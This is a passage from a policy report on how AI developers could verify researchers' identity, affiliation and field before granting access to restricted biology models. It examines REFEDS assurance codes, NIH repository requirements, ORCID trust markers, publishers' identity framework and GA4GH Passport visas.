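The last group of codes concerns affiliation. A university can use them to promise that values such as "employee" or "member" will match its records within 31 days, or within one working day, of a change to the record. That change may come well after the person leaves. Suppose Ana Ruiz's contract ends on 30 June and the personnel office enters her departure on 20 July. Under the 31-day code, her login may still describe her as an employee until 20 August. She may keep the label longer if the university gives leavers a grace period, and neither code requires the university to close her account. The promise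 doesn't cover people listed as "affiliate", so it leaves out many visiting scientists.

REFEDS bundles the codes into two profiles, Cappuccino for low-risk research and Espresso for uses that need a verified identity. Cappuccino requires "medium" proofing and Espresso requires "high". Both require the unique identifier, but they require the 31-day promise only if the university sends affiliation, so a developer that asks for Espresso should ask for affiliation separately.

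### The multi-factor profile

A separate profile covers how the person logged in today, which these codes don't describe. REFEDS (2026) published the current version in June.

A login counts as multi-factor if it combines at least two of four kinds of evidence: something the user has, knows, is or does. The two must be independent, so that someone who steals one cannot use it to reset the other. When a service asks for multi-factor login, the university either performs it and confirms that it did, or returns an error. If the second factor is out of order and the university lets people in with a password alone, it must not send the confirmation.

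The June version adds a stricter grade, phishing-resistant login. An attacker can get past ordinary codes by building a fake login page and passing what the victim types to the real one. A phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware security key, works only with the genuine site. A developer has to request this grade by name, because a university that receives an ordinary request must reply with the ordinary grade even if it used the stronger method.

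A confirmation may also refer to a login from earlier in the day, since the profile lets a university reuse an existing session. The reply should include the login time, and a developer can require a new login. A scientist can still deliberately share her access, though a hardware key is less convenient to lend than a password because she can't use it while someone else has it.

### How many universities were ready

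Universities reacted quickly to the eRA deadline. Barton (2023), in *An Update on the InCommon Community's Readiness to Support NIH*, reports that support for signalling multi-factor login rose by more than 200%, to over 200 schools. That is roughly a third of the 580 InCommon identity providers that eduGAIN listed in 2025. Universities also benefited from releasing the basic information, because NIH automatically connects those that do, which cut the wait from several weeks to one day.

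In *NIH Update July 2023*, Barton (2023) says that, according to NIH's logs, most researchers still used Login.gov, the US government's login service, even though many could have used their campus accounts. He suspected that nobody had told them they could. People with several roles in eRA had no choice but to keep using its own accounts.

There seems to be no comparable public count of universities for identity assurance. The closest substitute is a survey that InCommon ran in autumn 2025, answered mostly by senior IT staff. Tracy (2025) reports in *Solving Research and Education's Identity Proofing Puzzle Together* that about 78% of respondents were aiming for NIST's IAL2 and about 55% for the REFEDS "high" grade. These are targets, not levels already reached, and people who answer a survey on identity proofing are probably more interested in it than most.

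Tracy also describes obstacles universities face. Companies that sell identity proofing often require a minimum number of checks far above what a university needs for its incoming students. International students are hard to verify, deepfake video threatens checks by video call, and funding tends to come only after an incident.

The organisational problem may be worse than any of these. Personnel offices, registrars and card offices each check identities in their own way, and one office often cannot reuse another's work. A university may have inspected Ana Ruiz's passport on her first day and still be unable to send the "high" code, because the evidence is in a personnel file that the login system cannot read. Ann West of InCommon, quoted in Lewis (2026), *From Ghost Students to Federal Requirements*, calls identity proofing a business problem rather than an IT one.

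Internet2 is trying to help universities with the cost and organisation of proofing. In early 2026 it invited bids from proofing companies, with a deadline of 17 February, so that universities could buy through a joint contract. It also set up an eight-week course in which universities plan their own proofing process. InCommon limits each round to 20 institutions, with up to three people from each, so each round reaches only a small part of the federation. NIH provides a tool that tests whether a university's login sends the right codes.

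Financial aid fraud may end up prompting more identity proofing on campuses than NIH does. Lewis cites an estimate that this fraud, in which people enrol under false or stolen identities to collect student aid, can cost institutions more than $100 million a year. Even colleges with no NIH-funded laboratory have a reason to stop it. But a college trying to prevent aid fraud will start by proofing its students, while AI developers are more interested in postdocs.

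### When the campus login falls short

NIH still lets in researchers whose universities cannot comply, and sends eRA users to Login.gov. For the repositories, NIH's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS) Project Service Offerings* explains that RAS can detect a user below IAL2 and prompt them to complete the missing identity proofing. NIDDK, the NIH institute for diabetes and kidney disease, lets people in the United States do this once through Login.gov or the private service ID.me, but users abroad have to use ID.me.

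These services may no longer be only a fallback. Lewis says that researchers can use campus logins that meet the stronger requirements. Yet FITBIR's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS)*, the login guide for a brain injury database, lists only government smart cards, Login.gov and ID.me. CDAS, a data request system at the National Cancer Institute, advises people with eRA accounts to choose Login.gov or ID.me. Terra's *RAS Integration for AnVIL Data* (2026) tells them to switch to one of the two to reach a large collection of genomic data. NIH's chief information officer named the same two services, and did not mention campus logins, when she described the agency's work on proofing this September in *Strengthening Trust and Leadership* (Falvella, 2026). A university that finishes the work by January may find that some repositories don't offer its login as an option.

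### What NIH requires besides a login

A proofed identity and a secure login only let a researcher apply. The Guidebook sets out what follows:

1. A permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher submits the request from an institutional email address. Postdocs and graduate students are not eligible, so Ana Ruiz's laboratory head would have to apply and name her on the form.
2. The request describes the aims of the research, the study design and the planned analysis, and explains how the work fits any limits on the use of the data.
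3. A signing official, who has the authority to bind the university legally, confirms the applicant's affiliation and seniority. Both sign the agreement, and the same person cannot fill both roles.
4. An NIH data access committee approves or rejects the request.
5. Approval lasts for at most 12 months. To renew it, the applicant and the signing official must prove their identities again, and the applicant reports on progress and any breach of the terms.

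RAS passes the committee's decision to the repository when the researcher logs in, as Rosen (2023) explains in *Supporting Science and Enhancing Security*. It uses visas, which are signed statements defined by the GA4GH standard.

NIH uses the login to establish who an applicant is and to recognise her when she returns. It relies on people who can review her case to check her post, field and project. The signing official is a better source on affiliation than the login's "employee" label, because the official has to vouch for a named applicant and sign the agreement on the university's behalf.

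The repositories also publish the names of approved users and their institutions, with a summary of each project. An AI developer could do the same, and outsiders might notice a suspicious entry. But scientists who fear being targeted for their research would presumably stay away.

### The 2025 rule on countries of concern

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the repositories starting 4 April 2025, with two days' warning. The ban is based on the institution's location and the notice does not mention citizenship, so its wording covers a Canadian employed by a university in Shanghai but not a Chinese virologist at one in Munich.

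Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that NIH ended projects already under way and that scientists in China could no longer log in to SEER, a database of US cancer cases. Researchers in mainland China had published 1,566 papers using SEER data by August 2020. NIH based the ban on a 2024 executive order and the Justice Department's rule for carrying it out, although that rule was aimed at commercial data transfers and neither document mentions the NIH repositories.

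An AI developer could enforce a rule of this kind fairly easily with university logins, because each one identifies the user's home organisation. It would need to watch for universities that use a single domain for campuses in several countries. Login.gov would help much less, because it verifies a person's identity but not her employer.

### What a developer with less leverage can expect

NIH could press universities in ways that no AI company can. InCommon's members hold more than 130,000 of the grants in eRA, and a biologist who needs a particular NIH dataset usually can't get it elsewhere, whereas she can try a competitor if one AI company's login fails. Even so, NIH will have waited more than six years between announcing its identity assurance requirement and enforcing it. A developer that asked universities to start proofing identities would probably wait longer, and many universities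 would never reply.

A model developer would do better to reuse what NIH has already obtained. Hundreds of universities can confirm multi-factor login. Those that can send NIH the "high" code for identity proofing could also send it to a developer without proofing anyone again, although someone on campus would have to agree to release it. The developer could accept that code where it exists and send everyone else to a government or commercial proofing service.

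If the developer offers services like Login.gov as an alternative to the campus login, many scientists will choose them, as NIH's users did. The developer would then have strong evidence of who those scientists are but none of where they work. eRA lets researchers link a Login.gov account and a campus account to the same record and log in with either. A developer could require both, using Login.gov once to verify a researcher's identity and the campus login regularly to check that the university still lists her.

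The signing official is harder to copy. University research offices already have staff who sign for NIH, and a developer could ask them to sign for a laboratory that wants a restricted model, but they would have little reason to hurry. It makes sense to require a signature only for the riskiest models, where a laboratory may be willing to wait and to press the research office for it.

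## ORCID: a researcher's identifier and the claims attached to it

A campus login does not describe a researcher's field, and NIH relies on a committee to judge her project. Her publications would help an AI developer judge her field and project, if it could be sure which ones are hers. Names are unreliable because several virologists may publish as A. Ruiz, and one of them may change her surname. Since 2012, ORCID, a non-profit registry, has given researchers a permanent 16-digit number, the ORCID iD, to attach to their papers, grant applications and job history.

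The iD belongs to the researcher, not her employer, so a developer could still recognise Ana Ruiz after she moved to another university and lost her campus identifier.

Almost anyone can get an ORCID identifier. Registration requires a given name, an email address and a password, and ORCID deliberately avoids defining who counts as a researcher. New users have to confirm their email address only if they want to edit their record by hand. ORCID doesn't collect dates of birth, phone numbers, passport numbers or national identity numbers, and its database has no fields for them.

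ORCID tries to limit each person to one record. It allows an email address on only one record and warns people who seem to be registering twice, but someone with another address can still create a second record. If a developer bans an iD, the same person may therefore return with a new one. The new record would start with no history, but this would hinder the person only if the developer asks for history.

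### What signing in with ORCID proves

ORCID iDs are public, so an applicant who types one into a form has proved nothing. She has to sign in, which works much like a university login:

1. The developer registers its service with ORCID and receives an identifier and a secret key.
2. Ana Ruiz clicks an ORCID button on the developer's page. Her browser takes her to ORCID's site and passes on the developer's identifier and the permissions it wants.
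3. She signs in with her ORCID password or with an account she has linked, such as a Google or university account.
4. ORCID shows her which service is asking and what it wants to do. She agrees.
5. ORCID sends her browser back to the developer with a one-time code.
6. The developer's server sends the code and its secret key to ORCID. In return it gets her iD, the name on her record and a token for further requests.
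7. The server reads her record. It sees the entries she has made public and, if she has given a member organisation permission, those she shows only to trusted parties.

The developer now knows that the person signing in controls this ORCID account. The name on the account is whatever she typed when she registered. Signing in through her university doesn't prove that she still works there, because the developer receives only ORCID's reply, not the university's statement about her. After she leaves the university, she can still sign in with her ORCID password.

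### Who added each entry

Researchers can add their own jobs, degrees, grants and papers to their ORCID records, and ORCID does not check these self-asserted entries. Member organisations, such as universities, publishers and funders, can also add entries with the researcher's permission. ORCID calls these member-added entries trust markers, and it records the source of every entry so that readers can tell the two kinds apart (ORCID, 2022).

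Readers can easily mistake a self-asserted paper for a confirmed one. DataCite's *Why don't my works have a trust marker in ORCID* describes two ways to add a work to a record. DataCite, which registers permanent identifiers for datasets and other research outputs, can add the work automatically if its metadata contains the researcher's iD, and the entry then gets a green check mark. The researcher can also find the work in DataCite's catalogue and link it herself, in which case she is the source and the entry gets no check mark. Both entries may point to the same genuine work, but the one she linked herself doesn't show that she wrote it.

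The markers differ a great deal in what they would cost an impostor.

| Marker | Who adds it, and how | What an impostor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | A university or other employer, from its staff or research systems or with an ORCID tool | A real post, or help from someone who can edit the records |
| Verified email domain | ORCID, once the researcher has shown that she can use the mailbox | Any working mailbox at the institution, including a student's or a stolen one |
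| Published work | A publisher or repository, usually through a registration agency such as Crossref or DataCite | An accepted paper, a purchased authorship or, at some repositories, a free upload |
| Grant | The funder | A successful application |
| Peer review | A publisher, after the review | An invitation to review, which fake reviewers also obtain |

An affiliation marker is the hardest of these claims to fake without an accomplice, but it doesn't change until the university updates it or the researcher removes it.

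Published works vary most in value as evidence. A paper in a good virology journal takes months or years of work and indicates the author's field. But a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers, may sell a place on the author list to someone who did none of the work. Some repositories, such as Zenodo, accept uploads from anyone and register them with DataCite, so an impostor could probably get a green check mark for an unreviewed document in an afternoon. A developer should therefore look at where a work appeared and not just count check marks.

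Grants are hard to fake because the applicant must first convince a funder's reviewers, and a grant describes a project as well as a field. Peer reviews are a less reliable sign of standing in the community than they seem, because journals often ask authors to suggest reviewers, and some authors suggest people who don't exist. If a journal accepts a fake reviewer's report and passes the credit to ORCID, the fake reviewer's ORCID record gains a genuine marker.

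A dishonest organisation could also join ORCID and vouch for anyone it liked. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report by STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, acknowledges this risk but notes that the source label would identify the organisation. ORCID may then remove the false data and end the membership of an organisation that refuses to correct it. The community can also dispute entries that researchers add themselves. These measures help only after someone notices a problem, and a developer may already have granted access by then.

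### Verified domains and institutional email

Only member organisations can add an affiliation, so for years a researcher whose university had not joined ORCID could not get a marker for her job. ORCID changed this in about 2024 by letting researchers display the domain of a verified email address, the part after the "@", while keeping the full address private. ORCID matches the domain to an institution in ROR, an open registry of research organisations. At the launch, ORCID said about 2.9 million active records had a verified institutional domain.

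Most of those domains were hidden from outsiders at first, because existing domains took on the privacy setting of the email address, which was usually "Only me". Under 5% of users make their email addresses public. Domains from newly added addresses follow the record's default setting, which is normally visible to everyone. A developer that finds no domain on a record can ask the applicant to change the setting.

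ORCID reasons that anyone who has verified an institutional address must have an association with the institution, but this was true only as of the day of verification. Ana Ruiz could verify her address in 2023, leave in 2024 and still have the domain on her record in 2026. ORCID planned to show the verification date, which a developer should check. Sending a new code to the mailbox gives more recent evidence. *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (Lloyd, 2026) recommends that publishers repeat this test periodically to catch people who have changed jobs.

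Even a current address may be weak evidence of expertise. The preprint server arXiv used to let first-time submitters post papers if they had an email address at a reputable institution, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Since 21 January 2026 they have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Jones (2026) reports that arXiv was trying to stem fraudulent submissions, many of them written by AI. The chair of its editorial council said the rule was mostly meant to discourage very junior, unskilled people.

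Many of those people presumably did belong to the institutions in their addresses. The email check was evidence of affiliation, but arXiv needed evidence of competence. A developer that opens a biology model to anyone with a university address would have the same problem with undergraduates. An endorsement from someone in the field is better evidence, though STM notes the unsolved problem of what should happen to the endorser if the newcomer turns out to be a fraud.

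### Two records side by side

Suppose two applicants sign in to a restricted biology model with ORCID. Both records have the name Ana Ruiz.

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Three weeks ago | 2017 |
| Job at example.edu | Added by the record holder | Added by the university in 2023, no end date |
| Email domain | None visible | example.edu, verified this year |
| Papers on virus evolution | 14, all added by the record holder | 9, of which 7 came through Crossref |
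| Grant | 1, added by the record holder | 1, added by the funder |
| Peer reviews | None | 5, added by two publishers |

For Record A, the developer has established only that the applicant controls the account. Someone who had looked up the real Ana Ruiz could have typed everything on that record in one evening. A program that only counted papers would still rank Record A higher.

The developer can also check the papers' metadata, since publishers often include authors' iDs in the public metadata they send to Crossref. If the metadata for the 14 papers gives Record B's iD for Ana Ruiz, then Record A is either an accidental duplicate or an impersonation, and the developer should ask which. If the metadata gives no iD for her, the developer still can't tell which record is hers. ORCID explains that many journals began by requiring an iD only from the corresponding author, so other authors'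 iDs may be missing.

Record B supports much more. The seven papers show that she has worked in a relevant field for several years, and the grant shows that a funder has reviewed a project of hers, though it may not be the one she wants the model for. The university's entry and the recently verified domain make it likely that she still works there, but a campus login would be better evidence of that. Neither record shows a passport name or a nationality.

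A record's dates are also useful. ORCID's summary of each record lists its markers and, according to the post *ORCID's record summaries make #TrustMarkers easy to see!*, shows when the record was created and last updated. STM advises caution with identities created shortly before use. But a first-year doctoral student may well have a three-week-old record with no markers, and it would be wrong to treat her as a suspect. Record A is only a reason to ask for other evidence.

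### How many researchers have markers

ORCID (2025) counted 10.65 million yearly active researchers on 11 December 2025, up from 8.4 million in May 2024. It had 1,518 member organisations in 70 countries, including 676 in Europe, 391 in the United States and Canada, and 136 in the Middle East and Africa. ORCID's *Now Available*, which introduces its annual report, adds that 125 organisations joined during 2025 and that ORCID launched two new consortia in Africa.

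In June 2024, Shillum, Petro and Demeranville, who all work for ORCID, reported in *How PIDs Demonstrate Identity* that 44% of active records had at least one marker. Publishers have contributed the most markers, so a developer is much more likely to find a confirmed paper than a confirmed job.

The best figures on confirmed jobs come from SCImago Labs' *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing*. SCImago, which ranks research institutions, matched the affiliations in ORCID's 2024 public data file to 9,720 institutions in its ranking. It then calculated the share of each institution's affiliations that the institution itself had added.

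Institutions had added only 307,969 of the 9.2 million matched affiliations, or 3.3%. The average share for a single institution was 0.89%. The whole file, including affiliations that SCImago could not match, contained 316,085 institution-added entries and 8.9 million profiles with an affiliation. Fewer than 4% of those profiles could have had an institution-added entry, even if none had more than one.

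| Region | Share of affiliations added by the institution |
|---|---|
| Pacific | 11.9% |
| Western Europe | 7.9% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% |
| Northern America | 2.0% |
| Africa | 1.5% |
| Middle East | 1.5% |
| Asia | 0.8% |
| Latin America | 0.7% |

The confirmed share was highest at universities, at 3.9%, compared with 0.9% in the health sector and 0.8% in private companies. A developer that required a confirmed job would turn away most academics and nearly all industrial scientists, who already have trouble with university federations.

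SCImago found that institutions that add more affiliations tend to rank slightly higher. Institutions in the top quarter of the ranking had added 1.71% of their affiliations on average, compared with 0.24% in the bottom quarter. The rank correlation was 0.23, so differences in one ordering account for only about 5% of those in the other.

SCImago acknowledges that this design cannot show cause. Rich universities can afford both good research and good record systems, and the data give no evidence that adding ORCID entries improves research. SCImago Labs also describes the study as joint research with ORCID, which would like more universities to add entries. The counts are two years old and omit affiliations that researchers keep private, but they are more useful to an AI developer than the correlation. Judging by them, a rule requiring university-added markers would probably favour people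 at prestigious institutions, for reasons unrelated to their honesty or skill.

### The publishers' identity framework

Scientific publishers have thought about fake researchers for longer than AI developers have, because paper mills forced them to. Most journals require little more than a working email address to submit or review a paper. One person can therefore submit a fake paper, invent its co-authors, suggest reviewers who don't exist and write their favourable reviews. Times Higher Education's *'Unseen' efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) reports that publishers working together now intercept about 1,000 paper-mill submissions a month.

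STM set up a working group on the problem in late 2023. For its 2024 report, the group asked publishers to rate ten ways fraudsters get into their systems, and twelve publishers replied. Fake personal email addresses were the most common. Fake accounts with outside login services (the survey's examples were ORCID and Google) came third, and accounts of this type that impersonated a real researcher came sixth. Stolen institutional email addresses came eighth, and accounts created through a corrupt or compromised administrator came last.

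STM concluded that journals could defend themselves by insisting on a confirmed institutional identity. The survey gives some support to this, but respondents were making educated guesses about a period when a free email address was usually enough. Fraudsters therefore had little reason to steal a university account, and they might try harder to get one if journals or AI developers began to require it.

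The group then wrote the Researcher Identity Verification Framework and released a draft in March 2025, with comments open until 31 May. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* recommends starting with existing systems, including university logins and ORCID trust markers, and offering other routes to people who lack them. The framework has four parts: assess the risk, offer several ways to verify, calibrate decisions about the results, and feed what the journal learns back into the system. A guest editor, who can accept papers, would face stricter checks than an author.

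In slides also titled *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, Northover assesses the methods against three requirements: individual identity, evidence of scientific work, and accountability, meaning some way to impose consequences if the person breaks the rules. A personal email address fails all three. Under the framework, each publisher chooses among the alternatives, but STM's earlier report ranked them roughly in order of use: university logins and institutional email first, ORCID markers for people who have neither, then commercial document checks, and direct contact by phone or video as a last resort.

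STM and ORCID disagree about the value of government identification. Shillum and colleagues argue that it is intrusive, hard to apply consistently across countries and useful mainly for suing a researcher, while a record of jobs, grants and papers is likely to correlate with being a genuine researcher. STM would rather have a verified identity with no scientific record than an impressive record that nobody can tie to a person, because a verified identity at least makes someone accountable. ORCID's position is reasonable for a journal, since the worst outcome is usually a retraction. STM's argument is stronger for a developer worried about pathogens, who may need to give the police a name.

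Publishers still have little experience with the framework in practice. *Trust through verification* (2025), a summary of a November webinar by the publishing software company ChronosHub, describes the company's prototype and says it hoped to run pilots. At the webinar, Andrew Heard of IEEE, the engineering society, said trust markers were essential because anyone can create an ORCID account. Lloyd, who belongs to the STM group and runs a company that sells identity services, wrote in April 2026 that relatively little had changed and that the use of trust markers and government documents still needed testing. Neither he nor ChronosHub reports pilot results, so nobody has yet shown how many fraudsters these checks stop or how many honest authors they put off.

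#### Authors the checks would exclude

The main objection is that good researchers would fail the check. Some have no university login, and others use personal email addresses because they change jobs often. Early-career researchers have few publications, and some universities have never connected their systems to ORCID. STM's principles of publishing include letting anyone contribute, and it says work from a famous institution should not carry more weight than work by unaffiliated researchers.

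The group responds by offering several routes. For example, a researcher without an affiliation could show a passport instead. Lloyd insists that these routes must be equivalent, or publishers will replace an integrity problem with one of exclusion. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) reports a similar view from STM's Hylke Koers, who also concedes that no framework can eliminate fraud.

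This reply works better for journals than for AI developers. A journal can judge the paper itself, so it mainly needs someone to hold responsible, and a passport identifies that person. If an independent virologist shows a developer her passport, the developer knows whom to hold responsible but has no finished paper to judge and no evidence that she is a virologist. She would also need to provide evidence of her work, such as published papers or a reference from a colleague.

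A second difference makes the publishers' case for cheap checks harder to apply to scientific AI models. Lloyd points out that paper mills use automated systems to create identities at scale for almost nothing, so even a small extra cost per identity could make them unprofitable. Someone who wants a biology model for an attack needs only one account. A check that takes an impostor two weeks to pass might ruin a paper mill but barely delay an attacker. Small obstacles would still discourage the curious and people who resell accounts in bulk.

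### ORCID as evidence of belonging to the scientific community

PhysioNet, a medical data repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, already uses ORCID in a process similar to an access check for an AI model. Much of its data is sensitive, and its staff were reviewing about 350 applications a week in 2022. Applicants take a course on research ethics, explain why they want the data and often name a reference. Both applicants and references can link their ORCID iDs by signing in. PhysioNet's *Trust Markers with ORCID* (2022) tells applicants that staff look for markers from publishers and employers when they review a record.

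Linking an iD speeds up the review, but according to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, a member of the team still checks that each applicant has a legitimate interest in the data. ORCID (2022) reports that users were linking about 190 iDs a month, or roughly one for every eight applications, so most applicants seem to have applied without linking one. ORCID (2022) also praises the time saved but gives no figures for it, or for how often staff caught an impostor.

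Carter and Butchello count an ORCID entry as one sign that a user belongs to the scientific community. Taken literally, this is too generous, because anyone with an email address can create an entry in a few minutes. An entry alone would add nothing to the email check that their framework already requires at the lowest restricted tier. The suggestion makes sense only if the applicant signs in to ORCID and the developer checks the source of each claim in the record.

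A sensible rule might accept several papers in relevant journals, added by publishers over more than a year, or one grant added by a funder. It should not require a job added by a university, because so few records have one. The developer would learn about a researcher's field from a record that passes, even if the researcher works in a company or in a country without a working federation, provided she publishes. But many industrial scientists publish little, and new doctoral students may not have published at all. The developer could ask a student's supervisor to sign in with ORCID and vouch for the student, as PhysioNet's references do.

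## GA4GH Passports: signed statements about a researcher

A developer that reads Ana Ruiz's ORCID record still has to decide for itself whether her papers and grant are enough. Committees that control access to human genetic data make a similar decision about every applicant. Since 2019, they have had a standard way to share the result, the Passport standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international coalition that promotes the sharing of genetic and health data. A Passport is a set of visas, each of which is a digitally signed statement of one fact about a researcher, such as that a certain committee has approved her to use a certain dataset.

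GA4GH wanted to spare researchers from proving the same things again at every repository. Someone who wants to compare genomes from three archives has to apply to three committees. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes rules that differ by repository, computing platform and country, and committees that often review applications by hand. The researcher may also have a different account in each place, so a computing platform may not recognise the username that a committee approved.

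The committee that decides on access is often separate from the organisation that stores the data. In 2021 the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA) handled permissions from 1,349 committees. Committees also increasingly prefer researchers to analyse data on cloud platforms instead of downloading it, for much the same reason that AI developers host their riskiest models. Copies of a dataset may therefore be stored on several platforms, each of which needs a reliable way to find out what each committee decided. Terra, a US platform, used to rely on data files from NIH, a method it calls brittle and error-prone.

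### From a committee's approval to the data

The exchange has four parties. The source is the organisation whose decision or knowledge the visa records, such as a committee or a university. The visa issuer is the service that signs the visa. The broker logs the researcher in, collects her visas and passes them on. The clearinghouse reads the visas and decides whether to grant access to the data, so it acts as a relying party. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

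Suppose Ana Ruiz wants to find out why some people's genes protect them from a virus, and needs a restricted set of human genomes.

1. The dataset's committee finds that her project falls within the permitted uses of the data and approves her application. The archive records the approval in its database.
2. She opens an analysis platform, which sends her to a broker. The broker logs her in, usually through her university.
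3. The broker asks one or more visa issuers for her visas. The archive's issuer looks up the approval, writes it out in the standard format and signs it. Her affiliation can become a separate visa.
4. The broker bundles the visas into a Passport, signs that too, and gives it to the platform's software.
5. The software presents the Passport to the clearinghouse that guards the data. The clearinghouse checks the signatures, dates and any conditions, and refuses access if anything is missing.

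GA4GH's *AAI FAQ* explains that signing each visa separately protects against a dishonest or faulty broker misreporting what the committee decided. The clearinghouse still has to trust that the broker logged in the right person, so it keeps a list of the brokers and issuers it accepts.

Software can also present a Passport directly to an API, which would suit scientists who use models through APIs. But someone who copies the Passport may be able to use it until it expires, as with a shared access key.

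### The five standard visa types

| Visa type | What it establishes | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffiliationAndRole | Her role at an institution | faculty@cam.ac.uk | Her institution |
| ResearcherStatus | That she meets a published standard for researchers | Bona fide researcher | Her institution |
| AcceptedTermsAndPolicies | That she, or an organisation, has accepted certain terms | Ethics terms for a class of datasets | The researcher herself |
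| ControlledAccessGrants | That she may use a particular dataset or other object | One EGA dataset | A data access committee |
| LinkedIdentities | That several accounts belong to the same person | A university account and an archive account | A broker |

The affiliation visa takes its ordinary roles from eduPerson, the vocabulary behind university logins, but allows only three of the eight values: faculty, student and member. A postdoc whose university lists her as staff would appear as a "member", the same value the university's librarians would get. Even "faculty" is vague, as GA4GH warns that universities apply it to people who do research, people who teach, and people in education who work with students.

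Communities can define narrower roles, such as "ega.researcher", in coordination with GA4GH. People without an institution can have a role such as "public.citizen-scientist@no.organization". An independent virologist could hold a visa of this kind, which a university federation cannot offer her, but somebody would still have to vouch for her.

LinkedIdentities connects accounts that belong to the same researcher. A committee may issue a visa to Ana Ruiz's archive account, while her university issues one to her campus account. The clearinghouse may combine the two visas only if a source it trusts has confirmed that both accounts are hers. In GA4GH's example, the broker issues the link after the user has logged in to both accounts. This shows only that the user can access both accounts, so someone who borrowed a colleague's password could attach the colleague's approval to their own account.

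### Reading a visa

GA4GH publishes a sample Passport for an imaginary Stanford faculty member. One of its visas, decoded and in plain terms, looks like this.

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Type | ControlledAccessGrants | Permission to use data |
| Value | EGA dataset 432 | What she may use |
| Source | A committee listed at EGA | Who made the decision |
| By | dac | A data access committee decided, not a colleague or a computer system |
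| Asserted | 8 February 2019 | When the committee decided |
| Issued | 26 January 2020 | When the issuer signed this copy |
| Expires | 8 February 2020 | When the visa stops being valid |
| Conditions | Role of faculty@med.stanford.edu, confirmed by Stanford | She must also hold this second visa |

Every visa also identifies its issuer and includes the issuer's ID for the researcher. It normally leaves out her name, because GA4GH advises against including personal details that the access decision doesn't require. A developer that wants to check sanctions lists would have to get the name elsewhere.

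The "by" field records who made the statement. Besides "dac", it can be "self" for the researcher, "peer" for a colleague, "system" for an entry from the institution's database, or "so" for a signing official. If the field is empty, the clearinghouse must treat the authority as unknown. A developer could require "so" for its riskiest model and accept "system" for others.

For dataset 432, the clearinghouse would apply roughly the following rule. It opens the data only if:

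- the signatures are valid and it trusts the broker, the issuer and the source;
- the visa's type, dataset, committee and "dac" entry match its own records exactly;
- the Passport contains a valid affiliation visa for faculty@med.stanford.edu, confirmed by Stanford's signing official or computer system;
- a trusted LinkedIdentities visa connects the two, if they use different identifiers for her;
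- access would end before either visa runs out.

To apply the time limit, the clearinghouse can use this test on each visa:

current time + requested duration < the earlier of (expiry time) and (asserted time + maximum age)

The clearinghouse chooses the maximum age, and can set it so high that it has no effect. Suppose it does, and the researcher asks on 1 February 2020 for five days of access. Her access would end on 6 February, two days before the dataset visa expires, so the clearinghouse grants the request. It would refuse a request for ten days, because the access would continue after the visa expired.

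Suppose the clearinghouse accepts affiliations only if they are at most 90 days old. Stanford's statement in the sample dates from 9 February 2019, so it passed that limit in May 2019. The clearinghouse must refuse even one hour of access, although the issuer signed the affiliation visa less than a week earlier. A developer that checked only the signing date would mistake a year-old statement for a new one. Developers should set a short maximum age for affiliations.

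### How long a withdrawn permission can survive

A visa that an issuer has already signed doesn't change if the committee reverses its decision or the researcher loses her post. GA4GH's *AAI OpenID Connect Profile*, the companion standard on how the parties exchange Passports, lets issuers provide ordinary visas without a way to revoke them. In that case, the committee can only stop the issuer from signing new visas and wait for the old ones to expire.

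In an alternative format, the clearinghouse can ask the issuer whether a visa is still valid, and a visa more than an hour old doesn't count unless the issuer confirms it. But GA4GH proposes to drop this format and tells new implementers to use the ordinary one, so the lifetime the issuer chooses matters a great deal. Lifetimes in published examples vary widely.

| Example | Time from signing to expiry |
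|---|---|
| Sample visa in NIH's technical guide | 12 hours |
| GA4GH's sample for dataset 432 | 13.5 days |
| Visa from an ELIXIR test system, given by Voisin and colleagues | 365 days |

If the committee withdrew its approval an hour after the issuer signed the visa, the visa could remain valid for another 11 hours in the NIH example and almost a year in the ELIXIR one. In practice, the delay is often shorter. In the older procedure that GA4GH says ELIXIR uses, the platform fetches the visas directly from the broker, so it can receive an updated list. The risk is greatest when software keeps an old Passport and presents it again.

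Access doesn't necessarily end as soon as a credential expires. Under GA4GH's rules, a clearinghouse grants no new access after expiry and may begin to remove existing access "shortly after". A developer hosting a model can close the session at expiry.

A source record that is rarely updated can delay a correction for longer than the visa itself does. *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation* describes a system that asked users to renew their affiliation every 12 months and let them log in with a Google, LinkedIn or ORCID account in between. If Ana Ruiz renewed her affiliation on 1 March and left her university on 1 April, a visa based on that record might describe her as a member for another 11 months. *Passport is the glue between the researcher, data and computing*, from CINECA, an international project on sharing health data, recommends checking affiliation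 at every login where possible.

### Who counts as a bona fide researcher

A ResearcherStatus visa links to the procedure used to establish that someone is a researcher, and it is only as reliable as that procedure. GA4GH's standard example is registered access, the lighter kind of authorisation that admits researchers as a group without reviewing each project. A registered user needs a ResearcherStatus visa to show that she is a bona fide researcher and an AcceptedTermsAndPolicies visa to show that she has agreed to the ethics terms. Both visas must refer to the same version of the procedure.

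A researcher can qualify for *registered access* if her institution confirms that she is a researcher, or if someone whose own institution has confirmed their status vouches for her. A person who qualified through a colleague can't vouch for anyone else, which prevents long chains of vouching. Vouching is mainly for students and trainees, whose supervisors would normally do it. Clinicians can qualify with a professional licence, and people who fit none of these categories can ask a data access committee to consider them individually.

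The group that designed the procedure considered using publications and ORCID iDs as evidence, but it doubted whether they show that someone is still active and worried about journals that publish almost anything for a fee. It chose employment and personal recommendations instead. A developer that wants to know someone's field would lose useful evidence, because a historian of medicine and a virologist can both hold the status if their institution calls them researchers.

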